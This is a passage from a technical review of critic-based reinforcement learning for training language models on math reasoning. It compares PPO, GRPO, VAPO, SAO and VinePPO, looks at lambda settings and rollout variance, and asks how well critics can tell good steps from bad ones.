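The outcome signal also fades when a critic is trained on bootstrapped targets. Far from the end of a solution, these targets consist almost entirely of the critic's own predictions for the next few dozen or few hundred tokens, so each update carries information about the outcome only a little further back. Using the outcome itself as the target ($\lambda = 1$) avoids this.

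Yuan and colleagues therefore used separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. In runs with an 8,000-token limit, accuracy on AIME problems was 5.6% with ordinary PPO and 35.8% with GRPO. With value pretraining and $\lambda = 1$ for the critic, accuracy was 41.3% when the policy's $\lambda$ was 0.95 and 41.9% when it was 0.99, but only 29.4% when it was 1. Noise seems to harm the critic less than the policy, because the critic averages over many targets, while noise goes straight into the policy's update.

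A fixed $\lambda$ still treats short and long answers very differently. Yue and colleagues tied it to the length $l$ of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The weights now add up to about $\alpha l$, so GAE's lookahead is proportional to the answer's length. The reward's weight on the first token is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length. Yue and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05. Qi and colleagues later chose 0.4, and Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) chose 1.5 in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

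| Setting | λ for a 1,000-token answer | Reward's weight on the first of 1,000 tokens | Reward's weight on the first of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻²²³ |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| α = 0.05 | 0.98 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| α = 0.4 | 0.9975 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| α = 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $\alpha = 0.05$, the first token still receives almost no signal directly from the reward. The outcome reaches it through the critic, which was trained on outcomes at $\lambda = 1$. Larger values of $\alpha$ reduce the reliance on the critic's intermediate predictions. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) instead relies more on them, which requires a very accurate critic.

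VAPO combined these three repairs with four other changes. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with VAPO scored 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 5% for ordinary PPO and 50% for DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. When Yue and colleagues removed one component at a time, the score fell to 11% without value pretraining, 33% without separate lambdas, and 45% without the length-adaptive $\lambda$.

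The critic does not account for all of VAPO's lead over DAPO. VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct solutions, and without this the score was 54%. The best run sampled 16 answers per problem. With one answer per problem and 16 times as many problems, the score was 55%.

### When a wrong critic biases the update

At $\lambda = 1$, a critic's errors drop out of the average update because its prediction $V_\phi(s_t)$ does not depend on the token that comes next. Summed over every token $a$ that the policy might write, its contribution is

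$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,V_\phi(s_t) = V_\phi(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = 0$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. A critic used in this way is called a *baseline*.

After step 2 of the worked solution, the policy can make the slip (true value 0.30) or count correctly (0.96). How strongly the update moves the policy from one to the other depends on the difference between their weights. At $\lambda = 1$, the average weights are $0.30 - V_\phi$ for the slip and $0.96 - V_\phi$ for the correct count, where $V_\phi$ is the critic's prediction after step 2. Subtracting the second from the first cancels $V_\phi$, so the difference is −0.66 whatever the critic predicts.

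At $\lambda = 0$, the critic's predictions after each option replace the outcomes. If the critic predicts 0.80 after both, the difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from the choice. If it predicts 0.85 after the slip and 0.75 after the correct count, the update trains the policy to make the slip.

Settings between 0 and 1 let in some of this bias. Write $e(s) = V_\phi(s) - V(s)$ for the critic's error. Substituting it into the GAE formula shows that errors change the weight on token $t$ by

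$$-e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\big[e(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, e(s_{t+2}) + \lambda^2 e(s_{t+3}) + \dots\big]$$

The first term is the harmless baseline error. The terms in brackets depend on which token the policy writes, so they can cause bias. At $\lambda = 0.99$ the factor $1 - \lambda$ is only 0.01, but it multiplies many terms. With $n$ tokens to go, the weights on the critic's errors add up to $1 - \lambda^n$, and the reward's weight falls by the same amount. With 1,000 tokens to go, the critic's errors have more than 99.99% of the total weight.

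Yuan and colleagues claim that training the critic with a different $\lambda$ from the policy's adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation correctly drops the critic's prediction for the current prefix, but later predictions remain if the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1. These add no bias only if the critic makes no errors or makes the same errors for every alternative. In *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that with exact values the average update is correct at any $\lambda$ above 0.

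### Best Practice Critic Optimization

Qi and colleagues looked for the remaining faults by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 1,500 iterations on 1,460 problems that it could already solve. A sound training recipe should bring the training reward close to 100%. If the reward stays lower, the optimization must be at fault, because the model has both the ability and the feedback it needs. The team started from a standard PPO implementation and changed one component at a time. They also tracked accuracy on AIME 2025, because a model can fit so few problems without getting better at mathematics.

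The first fault came from PPO's clipping rule and had little to do with the critic. Even at $\lambda = 1$, it made the training reward rise and then collapse. With the usual limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.001 only to 0.0012 before the objective stops growing, while a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6. A variant called DPPO limits the absolute change in probability instead, and with it training was stable. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made training unstable again, as the bias argument would suggest. Qi and colleagues kept this setting as a stress test, reasoning that a recipe that trained stably under it must be controlling the critic's errors.

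They next looked at the range of the predictions. A success rate must lie between 0 and 1, but most critics end in a linear layer that can output any number, and this one produced values well outside the range. Qi and colleagues passed its output $z$ through a function that cannot leave it:

$$V_\phi(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z$$

(Here $\pi$ is the number.) The extreme predictions disappeared, and the training reward approached 1.

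The third change was to train the critic on the observed outcome, as Yuan and colleagues had done. The experiment also showed that *explained variance*, which teams often use to judge a critic, can be misleading. It is 1 minus the variance of the critic's errors divided by the variance of its targets. A perfect critic scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. With targets built at $\lambda = 0.99$, explained variance quickly approached 1 because the critic was mostly predicting its own earlier predictions, while the policy's training remained unstable.

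The fourth fault was the common practice of rescaling the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As the policy learns to solve the training problems, the true advantages shrink towards zero, and the updates should shrink with them. If the standard deviation has fallen to 0.01, rescaling multiplies the advantages by 100, along with their noise. Subtracting the mean can also make a small positive advantage negative. Without rescaling, the model fitted the training problems about as well and did better on AIME.

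Qi and colleagues then gave the reference answer to the critic but not to the policy. This partly answers Kazemnejad and colleagues' objection that a critic must learn to recognize promising solutions. A critic given the answer 47 can detect that "so there are 7 of them" leads to 46, but it must still predict whether the policy will correct the mistake. The baseline argument still holds with this extra input. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, explain that information hidden from the policy is safe to use if it is independent of the next token, given the text so far. A reference answer meets this condition because the problem alone determines it.

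When the critic was given the answer, its explained variance was higher and the training reward rose faster, but AIME accuracy peaked earlier and then declined. On a small set of problems, a more accurate critic helped the model overfit sooner.

The last change was the length-adaptive $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.99, the model fitted the training problems fastest, but its AIME accuracy fell after an early peak. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The adaptive version, with $\alpha = 0.4$, gave the best compromise. A little bias is apparently worth accepting once the critic is good enough, which fits the results of Yuan and colleagues.

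A stronger test of the full recipe, Best Practice Critic Optimization, used about 40,300 problems and allowed answers of up to 24,000 tokens. It compared the recipe with Dr. GRPO, which has no critic. Dr. GRPO used 16 answers per problem, while the critic-based method used one answer per problem and 16 times as many problems, so both trained on the same number of answers. Both also used DPPO. The critic-based method did better in training and on AIME 2025. It also beat an older critic recipe that had outcome targets and a length-adaptive $\lambda$ but lacked bounded predictions and unscaled advantages. On this larger set, showing the critic the reference answer improved AIME accuracy, which suggests that the earlier overfitting came from having so few problems.

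The method beat the group-based baseline on one 30-billion-parameter model and roughly matched it on another. These comparisons count answers but not the computation and memory that the critic needs. They also change both the use of a critic and the number of different problems the policy sees. A policy that sees 16 times as many different problems might learn more even with a mediocre critic.

### Training from a single answer

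Besides adding variety, using one answer per problem suits asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from answers as they arrive while other machines write new ones. GRPO has to hold back the early answers in each group until the slowest one is finished, and by then the policy has changed. Hou and colleagues' method, SAO, removes the groups and relies on a critic. It updates the critic twice for every policy update so that the critic can keep up with the policy. It also freezes the critic's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, because training them had produced very large and unstable gradients.

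SAO and GRPO were each used to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems with Python. SAO used batches of 128 problems with one answer each, and GRPO used batches of 16 problems with eight answers each.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| SAO, one critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| SAO, attention layers not frozen | 90.6% | 74.5% |
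| GRPO with SAO's clipping rule | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| One answer, average of recent rewards instead of a critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |

In the bottom row, the critic is replaced with the average of the last eight rewards for the same problem, a simple estimate of how hard the problem is. Scores drop by more than 17 points on both exams, which suggests that a single answer is not enough without a good baseline. SAO has since been used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

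Hou and colleagues also had to pretrain the critic on a large amount of data. That critic is not public, so Bai and colleagues rebuilt the method without a pretrained critic, using a 4-billion-parameter model. On ordinary mathematics problems, averaged over three years of AIME, their version trailed GRPO by 9.9 percentage points after 100 steps, 11.1 after 200 and 1.7 after 500. When the model could use Python, the critic-based method trailed by 6.0 points at first but led by 1.4 at the end.

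Bai and colleagues blame the untrained critic for the slow start. When the policy began to learn, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on the ordinary problems, far worse than guessing the average. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because explained variance reached zero by about step 30 and training accuracy fell behind GRPO only after step 50. They also suggest that in a plain written solution, token-level credit adds little to a comparison of whole answers.

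The repair starts with groups of eight answers. The policy trains with GRPO's advantages, while the critic learns to predict how much better or worse each answer does than its group's average. Without subtracting the average, a critic can reduce its loss just by recognizing hard problems. Once the critic can rank correct answers above wrong ones, training switches to single answers and ordinary GAE. This raised the final average on the ordinary problems to 67.0%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO and 61.9% for the version without the repair.

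Pretraining can also fail if it uses the wrong examples. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2026) examined a 35-billion-parameter model's answers of more than 24,000 tokens. Only 5% of them were correct at the start of training, compared with 62% late in training. A critic that has seen only the early answers may learn to predict that long answers are wrong. *S3AC* pretrained its critic on answers from policies of different strengths, and the critic's predictions were more accurate early in training. The policy also ended up better, although the amount of training data for this critic was different too.

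Shen and colleagues' critic-based method, trained on single answers, averaged 80.9% over seven mathematics, science and image-reasoning benchmarks. A critic-free method that subtracts the average reward of the whole batch peaked at 70.4% and then declined, while GRPO with groups of eight answers reached 76.4%. Part of that lead comes from also using the critic to pick problems of medium difficulty before the model attempts them. In a separate comparison, this selection added about 2.5 points to single-answer training. On a 397-billion-parameter model, Shen and colleagues left the selection out and trained both methods on groups of answers. The critic-based method averaged 87.3% and GRPO 85.1%, which is better evidence that a critic still helps at that size.

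### Smaller critics

A PPO critic is usually as large as the policy. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller critics in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*. A critic with 1.7 billion parameters could guide an 8-billion-parameter policy but not a 14-billion-parameter one, which needed a critic with 4 billion parameters.

Averaging the predictions of two small critics barely helped at first. Both critics started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data, so they made nearly the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues then divided the answers to each problem between the critics, so that both trained on every problem but on different attempts at it. This made the critics' predictions differ enough for averaging to be useful. With this change, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could guide the 14-billion-parameter policy. Two 4-billion-parameter critics did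 better still, beating GRPO by about three points on average over four benchmarks, and peak memory was about 20% lower than with a full-sized critic.

The three points also include the effect of two changes to the policy's training. The policy isn't updated where the critics agree most closely, and training doesn't encourage exploration where they disagree most. Dividing the answers requires several per problem, so the method also gives up one advantage of a critic. Groups of 32 answers worked well.

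### Why the batch size matters

Most of these comparisons use a single batch size. Wei and colleagues varied it in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average update and the true gradient, so it is 1 for an unbiased method and lower for a biased one. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much the updates vary. With $B$ answers in a batch, the expected cosine is roughly

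$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise but cannot raise the result above $c$. Suppose a critic-based method has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$. With a batch of 16 answers, the critic-based method's updates point in a better direction than GRPO's (0.30 against 0.20). The two methods are equal at about 430 answers, and by 1,024 GRPO is ahead (0.85 against 0.76).

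Training on mathematics followed this pattern. Wei and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model, answers of up to 4,096 tokens and critics that could see the reference solution. With batches of 4 and 16, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points. At batches of 1,024 and above, GRPO beat the version of PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$, which relies heavily on the critic, and tied with the versions at 0.5 and 1.5. On longer tasks, in which a model operates a computer through text commands, PPO led at batches of 128 and 512, and GRPO matched it only at 2,048.

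Hou and colleagues' batch of 128 is small by this standard, so GRPO might have come closer to SAO with a larger one. But Shen and colleagues trained a 397-billion-parameter model on 1,024 answers per update, and the critic still helped. The length of the answers, which could reach 62,000 tokens, may be part of the reason. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, GRPO needed larger batches to match training with a critic when the tasks were longer.

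## How many rollouts a comparison of steps needs

A rollout estimate is unbiased, so all of its error comes from chance, and the size of that error is easy to calculate. Nine rollouts are usually enough to tell a promising prefix from a hopeless one, but often too few to show whether a single step helped, because most steps change the value only slightly and the estimates before and after the step are both noisy.

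### The noise in a difference

Suppose a rollout from some prefix succeeds with probability $p$. Its reward $R$ is 0 or 1, so $R^2 = R$ and both have the average $p$. The variance of one reward is $\mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mathbb{E}[R]^2 = p - p^2$, and averaging $K$ independent rewards divides it by $K$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

If the next step moves the value from $p$ to $q$, its estimated advantage is $\hat q - \hat p$. The two batches of rollouts are independent, so their variances add:

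$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q - \hat p) = \frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{K}$$

If a step raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.60 and $K = 9$, the estimated advantage has a variance of 0.49/9. Its standard deviation is therefore about 0.23, more than twice the true advantage of 0.10. Under a normal approximation, the estimate has the wrong sign about a third of the time. An exact count, which allows for ties, gives the right sign 58% of the time and the wrong sign 25% of the time. In the other 17%, the two batches have equally many successes, so VinePPO skips the step.

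The standard deviation must fall to 0.05 for the true advantage to be two standard errors from zero. That takes $4 \times 0.49 / 0.10^2 = 196$ rollouts from each prefix.

| Rollouts per prefix | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of the wrong sign (normal approximation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 40% |
| 9 | 0.23 | 33% |
| 64 | 0.09 | 13% |
| 196 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 512 | 0.03 | under 0.1% |

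The required number depends on the square of the advantage, so a step half as large needs about four times as many rollouts. The steps of the worked solution about multiples of 3 and 5 differ enormously in this respect:

| Step | Value before and after | Chance of the wrong sign with K = 9 | Rollouts per prefix for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 42% | about 800 |
| 2 | 0.55 → 0.90 | 4% | about 11 |
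| 3 | 0.90 → 0.30 | under 0.1% | about 4 |
| 4 | 0.30 → 0.95 | under 0.1% | about 3 |
| 5 | 0.95 → 1.00 | 0% | 76 |

Step 5 ends in a known reward of 1, so only the value before it needs an estimate, and that estimate cannot exceed 1. A handful of rollouts is enough to detect the mistake in step 3 and the recovery in step 4, but no practical number is enough to detect the small benefit of step 1.

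### The case for one score per answer

If most step-level weights are mostly noise, a training team may do better without them. GRPO's single score needs only the answers that the policy has to write anyway, whereas VinePPO with nine rollouts per prefix needs 360 extra rollouts for eight five-step solutions to one problem. The team could instead sample hundreds more complete answers for GRPO and train on all of them. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a control in which GRPO uses the extra rollouts for additional whole answers. Without such a control, a comparison can't separate the benefit of step values from the benefit of more sampling.

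The most direct evidence for this view comes from Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*. For eight answers to the same problem, they estimate the value of each answer's prefix at a given point, using $K$ rollouts per prefix. They then subtract the average of the eight estimates and divide by their standard deviation, as GRPO does with final rewards. At $K = 8$, they found that early tokens often received advantages with the wrong sign, and that the advantages were less accurate overall than GRPO's single score.

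In one simulation in the appendix, each of the eight prefixes had a known success rate, and an estimate counted as correct only if it gave all eight advantages the right sign. When the success rates were close together, estimates from even 512 rollouts per prefix were correct less than half the time. Sign errors were most likely for prefixes near the group average. One such prefix had a true value of 0.55 and a true advantage of +0.24 after rescaling, but its estimated advantage from eight rollouts was sometimes negative.

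The test is strict because even if each sign were independently right 90% of the time, all eight would be right only 43% of the time.

Teng and colleagues also sorted groups by how many of their eight answers were correct. With eight rollouts per prefix, the signs were reliable only when all the answers were correct or all were wrong, and such groups provide no training signal for the policy. In mixed groups, the accuracy of the signs for early tokens often fell below 50%. The signs were least accurate in groups with about four correct answers.

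The signs became steadily more accurate as $K$ rose from 8 to 8,192, and from $K = 512$ upwards the rollouts consistently beat GRPO's single score. At $K = 8{,}192$, nearly all the signs were right and the average error was close to zero. Fine-grained credit therefore has an advantage in principle, but $K = 8{,}192$ requires about a thousand times as many rollouts as $K = 8$.

### VinePPO with one, three and nine rollouts

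Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B using VinePPO with $K$ set to one, three and nine rollouts per prefix, and accuracy on both MATH and GSM8K rose with each increase. Even the small values of $K$ worked well, although they had expected that noise might be an obstacle. Guo and colleagues likewise found four or nine rollouts sufficient for training, and point out that the variance of a 0-or-1 reward is at most 0.25.

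Training can tolerate this much noise in individual weights because each update adds up weights from hundreds of solutions, and the errors partly cancel. Suppose the same kind of choice comes up in many problems, and one option always raises the value from 0.50 to 0.60. At $K = 9$, a single weight has a standard deviation of 0.23. The average of 22 such weights has a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as one weight based on about 196 rollouts per prefix. VinePPO trains on 512 solutions per iteration for up to 1,000 iterations, so common choices recur far more than 22 times. A rare choice may come up too few times for the errors to cancel, and training can then make the worse option more likely.

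PPO's weight at $\lambda = 1$ relies on a single outcome, so it is noisy too. For the same step, its standard deviation is 0.49 with an exact critic, compared with 0.70 for VinePPO's weight at one rollout per prefix ($K = 1$) and 0.40 at three ($K = 3$). On this calculation, step-level rollouts begin to improve on the single outcome at about three per prefix, far below 512.

The test of different $K$ kept the number of training solutions the same, so the run with $K = 9$ sampled about nine times as many auxiliary rollouts as the run with $K = 1$. The test therefore shows that less noise helps, but not that it helps more than larger batches of solutions would have. Runs with larger $K$ did reach a given accuracy in less running time, even though each iteration was slower.

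### Whether the two findings conflict

Both findings can be true, because the experiments measured different things:

| | Teng and colleagues | Kazemnejad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where they estimate values | At token positions throughout the answer | At the ends of steps |
| What they compare a prefix with | Other answers at the same position | The same solution one step earlier |
| How they rescale advantages | Separately within each comparison group | Once over the whole batch |
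| Length limit in training | 3,072 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Measure of success | Sign and size of each advantage | Test accuracy after training |

The rescaling matters most at early positions. Suppose the eight prefixes have values close to 0.50, with a true standard deviation of 0.02. With eight rollouts each, sampling noise alone gives the estimates a standard deviation of about 0.18. Dividing by this standard deviation turns the noise into advantages of typical size 1, as large as those at a position where some answers have gone badly wrong. VinePPO's batch-wide rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the advantages, so the slip in step 3 still gets a much larger weight than a routine step.

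Sign accuracy also overstates how much errors matter when the estimates will be averaged. A weight of −0.11 on a helpful step is an error, but it matters little if the same kind of step gets +0.33 in the next solution. When choosing between two candidate steps, a wrong sign leads to the wrong choice because there is no averaging to correct it.

One part of the simulated result is hard to explain by noise. The rest of an answer is a rollout from each of the answer's prefixes, so GRPO's outcome is a Monte Carlo estimate with $K = 1$. Eight fresh rollouts must estimate a prefix's value more accurately than this single one, averaged over the answers the policy writes. If a prefix has a value of 0.55 in a group that averages 0.50, its own outcome correctly places it above the average 55% of the time, while eight rollouts from each prefix do so about 62% of the time.

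A single outcome could do better in a simulation where the values of correct answers rise steadily towards 1, because the outcome would then show which answers had higher values at earlier steps. Real solutions rise less steadily. The worked solution, for example, had a value of 0.30 after step 3 but still ended correctly. The threshold of 512 rollouts may therefore depend on how the simulated answers were constructed, but small differences would be hard to detect however they were constructed.

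Teng and colleagues also kept rollouts in their own training method. They estimate the value at one point in each answer, chosen at random between one-sixth and one-half of the usual length. The policy writes eight opening segments, the method keeps a typical one, and the policy then writes eight continuations from it. The average reward of the continuations is the opening segment's score. The baseline is a running average of earlier rewards on the same problem, so the method never has to rank eight opening segments by noisy scores. The method trains the policy on the continuations with GRPO. Before each continuation, it repeats the original problem after the opening segment so that the model can ignore a bad start. This shortcut is the "skip connection" in the paper's title.

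With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method averaged 42.5% over eight benchmarks, compared with 30.2% for GRPO and 40.9% for the best of the other baselines. To test the contribution of the rollout estimate, Teng and colleagues replaced it with the outcome of the opening segment's own single completion. The average over six mathematics benchmarks fell from 48.7% to 46.6%. Eight rollouts at one well-chosen point therefore helped, although Teng and colleagues argue against using eight at every point. None of the baselines estimated values by rollouts at every step, so the paper does not show that VinePPO would have performed worse than GRPO in training.

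### Early steps, late steps and long solutions

Rollout noise is largest at a value of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, because almost all rollouts from a prefix with a value near 0 or 1 return the same reward. With nine rollouts, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.17 at a value of 0.50, 0.10 at 0.90 and 0.03 at 0.99.

Early in a solution, the value is close to the model's success rate on the whole problem. The most useful training problems are those the model solves some of the time, so the estimates for their early prefixes are among the noisiest. By the last lines, the answer is usually settled and the value is near 0 or 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO's estimates with reference values from 256 rollouts and found that the error shrank as the solutions progressed. The reference values also have some error. Near 0.5, the difference between two of them has a standard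 deviation of 0.044, so they cannot reliably give the sign of an advantage much smaller than 0.09.

The length of a solution makes early comparisons harder still. *TRACE* proves that the squared changes in value from a prefix to the end of a solution add up, on average, to $V(1-V)$, where $V$ is the value of that prefix. From a value of 0.5, the total is 0.25. If $n$ steps share it equally, each has a typical advantage of $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. Detecting such a step at two standard errors takes about

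$$K \approx \frac{4 \times 0.5}{0.25/n} = 8n$$

rollouts per prefix while values remain near 0.5. That is 80 rollouts for a ten-step solution and 800 for a hundred-step one. Since the number of prefixes grows as well, the total rises with the square of the number of steps.

In practice, the changes are far from equal, since most steps in VinePPO's solutions had an advantage of about zero and a few had large ones. If three steps accounted for all the change in value, about 24 rollouts per prefix would be enough to detect each of them, however many routine lines lay in between. This is a reason to place a few boundaries around the uncertain tokens, as Guo and colleagues do, rather than estimate a value after every line.

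Low noise near zero can also give a misleading impression of accuracy. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, analyses a solution in which the model must make a series of correct choices and any wrong one is fatal. Suppose it makes the current choice correctly with probability $p$ and would then succeed with probability $P$. The correct choice has an advantage of $(1-p)P$. If the value before the choice is known exactly, the number of rollouts needed to bring the noise down to the size of this advantage is

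$$n = \frac{1-P}{(1-p)^2 P}$$

With $p = 0.5$, four rollouts suffice when $P = 0.5$, but about 400 are needed when $P = 0.01$, because the advantage shrinks faster than the noise as $P$ falls. A wrong choice is easy to recognize because every rollout after it fails, while evidence for the right choice depends on rare successes.

Li concludes that a critic that learns from its own later predictions is better suited to very hard problems, because it doesn't have to wait for complete successes. Such a critic would need to distinguish a value of 0.01 from one of 0.005, but an ordinary squared-error loss barely penalizes confusing them. Li therefore suggests predicting the logarithm of the value. The argument is theoretical and includes no training runs.

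### Spending rollouts where they matter

A fixed $K$ gives as many rollouts to a prefix whose outcome is nearly certain as to an uncertain one. If all rollouts take the same compute, the total variance of the value estimates is smallest when the number of rollouts at each prefix is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For the worked solution, this divides the 45 rollouts roughly as 11, 11, 7, 10 and 5 instead of nine each. The total variance falls by only about 8%, because $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ changes slowly when $p$ is near the middle of its range.

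The gain is larger when most prefixes have success rates near 0 or 1. With two prefixes at 0.50 and eight at 0.99, the same rule would cut the total variance by about 44%. *TRACE* studied a model answering questions that required several searches. Many problems and prefixes had success rates near 0 or 1, and a small share of all problems and prefixes accounted for much of the variation in outcomes.

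The right allocation of rollouts depends on the values they are meant to estimate, which aren't known in advance. One solution is to sample in stages. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, start with six rollouts from each prefix and add more until the estimate seems certain enough or the total reaches 32. They sort the rollouts into three clusters by length and by the model's confidence, and use the uncertainty within the clusters to decide when to stop. The final estimate is still the fraction of rollouts that succeed.

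Stopping early can bias the estimates. Suppose a simpler rule stops after six rollouts if all six agree and otherwise continues to 32. A prefix with a true value of 0.70 would then receive an average estimate of 0.73, because six straight successes end the sampling with an estimate of 1, while mixed results lead to more rollouts. Ma and colleagues use their estimates as labels for a process reward model, where a small bias may not matter much. In VinePPO, the same bias would undermine the guarantee that the average update is correct.

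Predicting the uncertainty before sampling avoids this problem. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do this for whole problems in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, a problem's contribution to the variance of the update in GRPO-like methods is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Their method predicts $p$ from recent results on similar problems, then samples more answers for problems of medium difficulty while keeping the total number of answers fixed.

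Across three models, two training methods, two budgets and two years of AIME, average accuracy rose in 19 of 24 comparisons and fell in three. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 14.8% to 21.8% with one of the training methods and an average of 16 answers per problem. The extra calculations added about 1% to training time. However, these results are for allocating complete answers, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test the approach on steps.

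Within a solution, using the model's own token probabilities to decide where to run rollouts takes little compute. Li proves that the absolute value of a token's advantage is at most 1 minus the probability the policy gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.95 can therefore change the value by at most 0.05. Detecting a change of that size when the value is near 0.5 would take about 800 rollouts per prefix, so there is almost no point in sampling around such a token. A token with a low probability may not matter either, since the alternatives may only be different phrasings of the same idea.

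Trees of rollouts put more samples near the start without any prediction. In Guo and colleagues' tree, six segments branch from the problem, six more branch from each of those, and each resulting prefix gets six endings. Each first-level segment's value is estimated from 36 endings and each second-level segment's from six, so the noisiest part of the solution gets the most samples. But the 36 endings share only six middle segments, so they contain less information than 36 independent rollouts.

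Cost pulls in the opposite direction, because a rollout from an early prefix has more text left to write. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026), which concerns models that act over several turns, weighs the two considerations. It tries an alternative at each decision with a probability proportional, within limits, to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{predicted chance that the outcome changes}}{\text{cost in tokens}}}$$

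The method therefore most often tests late decisions, which take little compute to test, and problems with mixed outcomes. It divides each result by the probability of running the test, so a decision tested a quarter of the time counts four times as much when it is tested. This keeps the average correct but makes the individual weights noisier.

A critic can also help to direct the sampling. *FOCUS* (2026), another method for multi-turn tasks, mixes a critic's prediction with the observed outcomes. If the prediction counts as much as $\kappa$ rollouts, the expected squared error after $N$ real ones is

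$$\frac{\kappa^2 e^2 + N\sigma^2}{(\kappa + N)^2}$$

where $e$ is the critic's error and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single outcome. Take a prefix with a value of 0.5 and let $\kappa = 4$. If the critic is off by 0.3, its squared error is 0.09, and nine rollouts reduce it to 0.02. If the critic is off by only 0.1, the squared error starts at 0.010 and the first rollout raises it to 0.016, because one random outcome is much less reliable than the prediction it modifies. A critic with an error of 0.1 at this prefix is as accurate as 25 rollouts.

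## Whether critics can tell good steps from bad

Researchers measure a critic's accuracy by taking prefixes from the policy's own solutions, estimating each prefix's value from many rollouts, and comparing the critic's prediction with this *reference value*. Four teams have done this, and their critics were fairly good at predicting which problems the policy would solve but much worse at predicting which steps raised or lowered its chance of success.

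### Predicting values and choosing between steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the critic from their own PPO runs. They sampled 256 rollouts from the end of each step in DeepSeekMath 7B's solutions to MATH problems. The critic often gave high values to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to prefixes from which it almost always did.

A value estimate counted as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the reference value. The critic's accuracy was low at first and rose to about 65% during training, while the accuracy of VinePPO's rollout estimates stayed between 70% and 90%.

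Both scores depend heavily on prefixes whose outcome was almost certain. An average of nine rollouts is a multiple of 1/9, and the multiples nearest to 0.50 are 0.44 and 0.56, both more than 0.05 away, so VinePPO could never be correct at a reference value of 0.50. For reference values between 0.2 and 0.8, at most one multiple is within 0.05, and the average of nine rollouts equals that multiple less than a third of the time. An overall accuracy of 70% is therefore possible only if at least 57% of the reference values were outside that range, and 90% only if at least 86% were. Much of the critic's 65% probably came from the same almost certain prefixes, where any prediction close enough to 0 or 1 was correct.

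In a second test, the team sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic's highest prediction was for the step with the highest reference value. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The critic's accuracy stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly, whereas VinePPO's estimates identified the best step with high accuracy throughout.

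The critic's error also grew towards the end of a solution, whereas the error of VinePPO's estimates shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic relied on memorization. The opening steps resemble its training data, but later steps vary more, so memorization helps less with them.

### How explained variance can mislead

The same critic had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which Kazemnejad and colleagues took as a sign that it was well trained. Qi and colleagues had found this measure misleading when the critic's targets contain its own predictions. It can be misleading even when the critic is compared with reference values, because the calculation pools prefixes from all problems, so a critic can score well just by recognizing which problems are hard.

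Suppose the average value of a problem's prefixes varies across problems with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the values of individual prefixes vary around their problem's average with a standard deviation of 0.15. The variances are 0.1225 and 0.0225, which total 0.145. A critic that outputs each problem's average and ignores the solution leaves only 0.0225 unexplained, so its explained variance is 1 − 0.0225/0.145, or 0.84.

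This critic can't tell good steps from bad. It gives the same value to all five candidates for the next step because they belong to the same problem and follow the same text, so it finds the best one only by chance, 20% of the time. Measuring the variance around each problem's own average would show this, because the critic would then score zero.

### Critics that learn how hard the problem is

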